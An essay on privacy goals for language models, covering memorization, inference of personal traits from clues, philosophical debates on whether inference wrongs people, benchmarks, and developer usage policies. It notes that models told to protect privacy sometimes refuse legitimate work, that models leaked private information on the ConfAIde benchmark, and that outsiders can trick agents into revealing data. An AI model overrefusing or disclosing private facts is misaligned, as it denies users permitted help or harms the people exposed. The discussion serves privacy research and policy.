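| Limit behavior | Breach | Breach if the writer is identifiable | Breach |
| Limit the clues that others expose | Breach by whoever posted the number | No breach, because the writer posted the clue | Breach if the tables are too detailed |

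Some of these verdicts depend on details. Denise's census record hardly affects the prediction on her block of 100 people, but on the block of ten where she is the only Black resident, the prediction depends on her record, so it would be a breach. The hook-turn writer uses a pseudonym, so the behavior goal covers them only if someone could connect the pseudonym to a person. For a few dollars, an AI agent can now make that connection for some people who post a lot, so a cautious developer would treat such writers as identifiable.

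The capability goal doesn't cover the phone number, because the model recalled it rather than inferred it. A developer that replaced its memorization goal with a capability goal would leave Marta unprotected. The behavior goal can cover all three cases, but it is the hardest to apply, because the model has to judge who is asking and why.

### The case for looking beyond memorization

Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers concentrate on memorization while the most pressing harms come from elsewhere. Their evidence is a count of 1,322 papers from eight leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and security.

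| Subject of the paper | Share |
|---|---|
| Leaks of training data | 48.4% |
| Leaks of users' chats through the provider | 43.6% |
| Inferring people's attributes | 5.8% |
| Leaks through AI agents and the documents they retrieve | 2.0% |
| Gathering facts by search | 0.2% |

The bottom three subjects make up 4.4 percent of the papers at machine-learning conferences, 13.4 percent at security conferences and 20 percent at language-processing conferences.

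The smallest figures are unreliable. GPT-4.1 sorted the papers, and one of the researchers checked a sample of 50 and found 96 percent sorted correctly. At that error rate, about 53 of the 1,322 papers would be in the wrong category, and the search category contains only about three. But errors of that size couldn't explain the gap between the top two subjects, at 92 percent combined, and the other three, at 8 percent together.

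The count also leaves out law journals, conferences on how people use computers, and papers about older statistical methods. It covers ten years, and for most of that time no model could profile a stranger from a few comments, so part of the imbalance reflects how recent the problem is. A count of papers also can't show which harms are worst. For that, Mireshghallah and Li rely on examples, such as an AI search feature on the Chinese social network Weibo. In April 2025, users found that searching for an account name could bring up personal details about the account's owner.

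They also argue that memorization is less dangerous than commonly believed, at least in the first and largest stage of training, when a model sees most documents only once or a few times. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that attacks that try to tell whether a document was in that training data did no better than random guessing in careful tests.

Neither paper concludes that developers can ignore memorization. Mireshghallah and Li cite work in which fine-tuning raised the memorization rate from at most 5 percent to between 60 and 75 percent. Du and colleagues warn that attacks on the original training data are improving as researchers combine evidence from whole documents and train hundreds of models for comparison. This evidence supports keeping the memorization goal and adding another.

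### Why not limit the capability itself?

Making models worse at inferring private facts would also make them less useful, because they need the same skill for ordinary tasks. A model that helps with diagnosis has to infer that a patient who is thirsty, tired and losing weight may have diabetes, as a doctor might, even if the patient never mentioned it. A chatbot writing Alice's sick-leave email has to infer that the recipient is her boss so that it can choose a suitable tone. The stranger who asks about the hook-turn writer relies on general knowledge that would also help a tourist planning to drive in Melbourne.

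It is also unclear how accurate a guess must be to count as a breach. Suppose a developer banned guesses that are more than 80 percent likely to be right. The model could still guess that the hook-turn writer is in Melbourne (50 percent likely) and that Denise is Black (75 percent likely). But it couldn't say that a resident of Lincoln County, West Virginia, is probably white, which anyone can learn from a published table.

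A limit on how much the clues improve the guess would fit these cases better. The hook turn multiplies the odds by 99 and Denise's surname multiplies them by 12, while the guess about Lincoln County uses no clue except the county. But a good medical test can raise the chance of a disease from 1 to 50 percent, and the same limit would stop a model from explaining the result to the patient. European regulators and judges have not provided a number either.

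A further objection is that people make such inferences all the time. The philosopher Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, considers someone who hides their politics but has outspoken friends. Facebook might infer the person's views from their friends' views, and so might anyone who knows the group. Mainz argues that if Facebook violates the person's right to privacy by doing this, people constantly violate one another's.

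### What changes when guessing is cheap

The usual reply is that cost and scale make the harm different. Du and colleagues emphasize that language models let attackers reach more people, faster and with less skill. At the rates in Staab and colleagues' Reddit study, profiling 100,000 forum users by hand would take about 21,500 hours, or more than ten years of full-time work, and cost about $430,000. Profiling them with GPT-4 would cost less than $4,000.

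Mainz holds that neither the number of people nor the accuracy of the guesses makes a difference in principle. That may be true of whether a single inference violates a right, but the overall harm could still differ. When an investigation was expensive, most people were safe because nobody had enough reason to pay for one. At four cents a person, an employer could profile every applicant, or a fraudster could search a whole forum for people who live alone.

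This is a better argument for restricting bulk profiling than for making models worse at reading. A website can slow down mass downloads, and a company can notice when someone uses one account to ask for thousands of home cities. Neither measure would help someone whose former partner asks only about them.

### Can an inference wrong someone?

How far a developer should go also depends on whether an inference can wrong the person it is about. On one view, only someone who holds a person's data can violate their privacy, by collecting the data improperly or revealing it. McSherry came close to this view when he doubted that privacy should include protecting secrets about a person, as opposed to secrets that come from that person. On this view, the leak of Marta's number would be a privacy violation, but the guess about Melbourne would not. The landlord who turns Denise away would still wrong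 her, but by discriminating against her rather than by invading her privacy.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave this view some support in 1975. She argued that you can violate a man's right to privacy by looking at or listening to him, but not by simply knowing something about him. She also thought that people can give up the right by accident, for example by leaving a private picture where a visitor can hardly avoid seeing it.

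Rumbold and Wilson (2018) disagree in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, and begin with the case of Radar, an app that the suicide-prevention charity Samaritans launched in 2014. People who signed up received an alert when someone they followed on Twitter posted something that suggested distress. The app analyzed these tweets without the knowledge or consent of the people who wrote them. The charity said that the tweets were public, "so user privacy is not an issue". Many people objected, and the charity permanently withdrew the app nine days after the launch.

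Rumbold and Wilson argue that nobody can waive a right without meaning to, so someone who publishes one fact on purpose keeps their right to privacy over other facts that they didn't know it would reveal. Similarly, if a couple argue loudly with the windows open, the neighbors can't avoid hearing them, but should still try not to follow the details or repeat them. In the main example, an actress called Annabel posts her DNA online to encourage others to donate theirs to research. A researcher works out from it that she has a rare genetic disorder and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson hold that he violates her privacy.

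On this account, Sherlock Holmes would infringe Annabel's right just by deducing the disorder from her stories at a party. Rumbold and Wilson accept this but limit the duty in three ways. Nobody has to avoid an inference they can't help making. Other considerations can outweigh the right, so you might tell your family that your sister has lost her job if they could then support her. And the duty covers only facts you have reason to think the person wants to keep private. By this standard, researchers may look for signs of flu in people's tweets, but not for suicidal thoughts.

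The last limit can work against minorities. Rumbold and Wilson describe an Orthodox Jewish woman in an English village who regards a photograph of her with her hair down as private. A neighbor who knows nothing about her beliefs would have no reason to think the photograph is private. Rumbold and Wilson therefore say that people should also consider whether someone might belong to a group with different norms. A chatbot given only a pasted comment has little information for judging this.

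Mainz rejects their account. Under his "Inference Principle", anyone who has obtained information legitimately can infer whatever they like from it without violating a right to privacy. In one example, Jones keeps telling his neighbor Tim about his pickup truck. Tim trains a model on public data, learns that owners of such trucks usually vote Republican, and correctly predicts Jones's vote. Tim obtained each piece of information legitimately, so Mainz can't see where a violation could have occurred.

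However, the inference is one of the steps, so the argument works only if making the inference was legitimate, which Rumbold and Wilson dispute. Mainz also argues that merely having a thought can't violate anyone's rights. This defends Holmes well but Tim less well, because Tim did more than think when he asked a computer to predict how his neighbor votes.

Mainz's other main objection is that Rumbold and Wilson ask too much of people. If Tim knows he couldn't help drawing the conclusion, their view seems to require him to look away from Jones's truck and put his fingers in his ears. He might even have to avoid learning logic. This is a serious problem for a theory about what people may think, but much less of one for a rule about chatbots, because a company can decide which questions its product answers without asking anybody to control their thoughts. But models told to protect privacy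 sometimes refuse legitimate work as well.

The two sides also disagree about telling others. Mainz says that someone who waives their right over some information also waives it over anything inferred from it. Annabel would then have no privacy complaint even about the newspapers. His reason is that information includes whatever logically follows from it. But Jones's truck makes his vote likely without logically entailing it, so it is less obvious that talking about the truck amounts to giving up privacy over the vote.

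Under Mainz's principle, a company can still do wrong by collecting the underlying information improperly, for example when Facebook copies the contacts in a user's phone without asking the people listed. It can also do wrong by misusing an inference, perhaps to manipulate voters. The possible wrongs under his principle therefore lie in collection and use, while Rumbold and Wilson's account also gives a developer a reason to restrict the inference itself.

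### Asking whether information flows as it should

Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, as Mireshghallah and Li summarize it, whether passing on information is appropriate depends on whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. The theory doesn't sort facts into public and private ones. For example, a patient might tell a doctor about an illness in confidence. Patients expect doctors to share such information with specialists, but not with employers.

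The theory can explain why the same inference is acceptable in one setting but not in another. An expert witness may estimate the race of thousands of voters to show a court that a district map is unfair. A landlord who uses the same formula to choose tenants brings similar information into a decision where it doesn't belong. In Alice's case, the chatbot may use its guess that she is ill to write her email, but it shouldn't pass the guess to an advertiser. The hook-turn writer told other forum users about a bad intersection, and it is hard to think of a norm that entitles a stranger to learn the writer's home city.

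The theory's weakness is that somebody has to know the norms. Mireshghallah and Li call it valuable but hard to put into practice, because laws, social expectations and individual wishes can conflict. They would give priority to what people actually need, and want researchers to ask people what that is. A new activity, such as having a chatbot read a stranger's old comments, may have no settled norm.

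ConfAIde, a 2023 benchmark, tests whether models follow such norms. According to Mireshghallah and Li, GPT-4 inappropriately revealed private information 39 percent of the time on this benchmark, and ChatGPT 57 percent. They report that models may detect that a message states something sensitive, yet often fail to account for whether the setting allows them to share it. These scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

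Later projects took their norms from the law. PrivaCI-Bench, by Li and colleagues (2025), uses privacy statutes, court cases and policy documents. GoldCoin, by Fan and colleagues (2024), trains models on invented court cases that apply laws such as HIPAA, which protects medical records in the United States. The trained models judged privacy cases 8 to 23 percent more accurately than the comparison models. But the law allows some disclosures that most people would consider improper, so a model could do well on such tests and still make those disclosures.

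Most of these tests also examine how a model handles a secret it has been given, not whether it infers new ones. The photo experiments by Chen, Cheng and colleagues are more relevant to inference, and in them a privacy policy barely made the small model Qwen more discreet.

Another approach is to control what the model receives. AirGapAgent (Bagdasarian et al., 2024) gives an AI agent only the information that its task requires, so an outsider can't trick it into revealing the rest. This is a strong defense against leaks of stored data but a weaker one against inference, because the information the task requires may be a clue, as it was in Alice's email.

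### What developers forbid

OpenAI and Anthropic both have rules against profiling, but the rules prohibit different things. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid people to profile others using their private or sensitive information without permission. They also forbid classifying people by their behavior, traits or biometric data, which includes "inferring sensitive attributes". Some other bans, such as those on inferring employees' emotions and on predicting crime from someone's profile alone, resemble bans in the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* lists both among the practices the Act prohibits. OpenAI's rule on inferring sensitive attributes also seems to cover inferences from what someone writes, unlike the Act's ban on inferring race or sexual orientation.

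Anthropic's *Usage Policy* depends more on the user's purpose. It forbids identifying or locating people from pseudonymous activity "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm". It also bans monitoring someone's location or online activity without consent, and compiling profiles for sale without the person's consent if the profiles serve another forbidden use. Its explicit ban on inferring race, politics or sexual orientation covers only inferences from biometric data. It generally allows journalism, security research and aggregated analysis.

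The two policies give different results for Denise. Both rule out the landlord's request, OpenAI's because he is inferring a sensitive attribute and Anthropic's because he is discriminating. Read literally, OpenAI's policy would also stop the expert witness from estimating voters' race for a court, though OpenAI grants exceptions in some cases. Anthropic's policy does not obviously ban that work.

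The hook-turn writer's case is harder to classify. OpenAI's policy doesn't define "sensitive", so it isn't clear whether a home city counts. Under Anthropic's policy, the answer depends mainly on what the stranger plans to do. A rule about purpose fits contextual integrity better than a ban on a kind of fact, but it is harder to enforce because a stalker can claim to be an old friend.

These rules bind the people who use the products, and a company can enforce them only if it finds out what users are doing. Anthropic says it monitors for violations and may suspend accounts. To catch people profiling strangers, a company has to keep sensitive records about its own users. Mireshghallah and Li point out that monitoring itself reduces users' privacy. In September 2025, they found that Anthropic could keep flagged conversations for up to two years and the scores from its automated checks for up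 to seven.

### Which party each goal should bind

A duty is fair only if whoever bears it could foresee the harm and act to prevent it. By this test, whoever trains the model is responsible for the memorization goal. Developers choose the data, can remove repeated passages, and can test what the model reproduces. They have known since at least 2021 that models can repeat personal details. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records takes on the same duty and has more reason to worry, because fine-tuning greatly increases memorization.

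Only whoever trains the model can limit how much one person's data affect it, because the noise has to be added during training. This duty is most reasonable for data such as hospital records, where the organization knows which records belong to whom and has promised confidentiality. A developer training on text from the whole web can't reliably find everything about Marta. It could still protect each sequence, as Google DeepMind did with VaultGemma, or each document, provided it makes clear that this doesn't guarantee the same protection for each person.

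It would be unreasonable to require the developer of a general model to remove the model's ability to infer personal facts. The developer can foresee the misuse, but it can't separate harmful inferences from useful ones before it knows who is asking. It can reasonably have a duty to measure how well the model profiles people and to publish the results, so that websites and the public know what to expect. A company that builds a system solely to guess sexual orientation from faces is in a different position, because it knows what the system is for and can choose not to build it.

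The company that runs the product is mainly responsible for the behavior goal, because it sees what users ask. It can also see patterns that no single answer reveals, such as one user asking about the same pseudonym every night. A developer that releases the weights loses this oversight, so its best chance to act is before release, when it can still decide whether to publish the model.

The person who asks also bears responsibility, and is often the only one who knows the purpose. A stalker, for example, can foresee the harm better than any company can. Someone whose AI agent reveals a private fact during an ordinary task has no such advantage. Mireshghallah and Li report that people are poor at spotting privacy problems in what their agents do, so asking users to check every message would give them a duty they can't perform well.

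The clues come from many parties, and the duty to limit them should fall on those who publish information about other people in bulk. A statistical agency can test its tables before releasing them, a forum can limit mass downloads, and a university can ask scholarship winners before naming them in a newsletter. The hook-turn writer is less able to limit clues than any of these. In the experiment by Wang, Taft and colleagues, people who looked for such clues did only slightly better than chance. It would be unfair to blame the writer for missing a clue that most people wouldn't notice even when looking for it.
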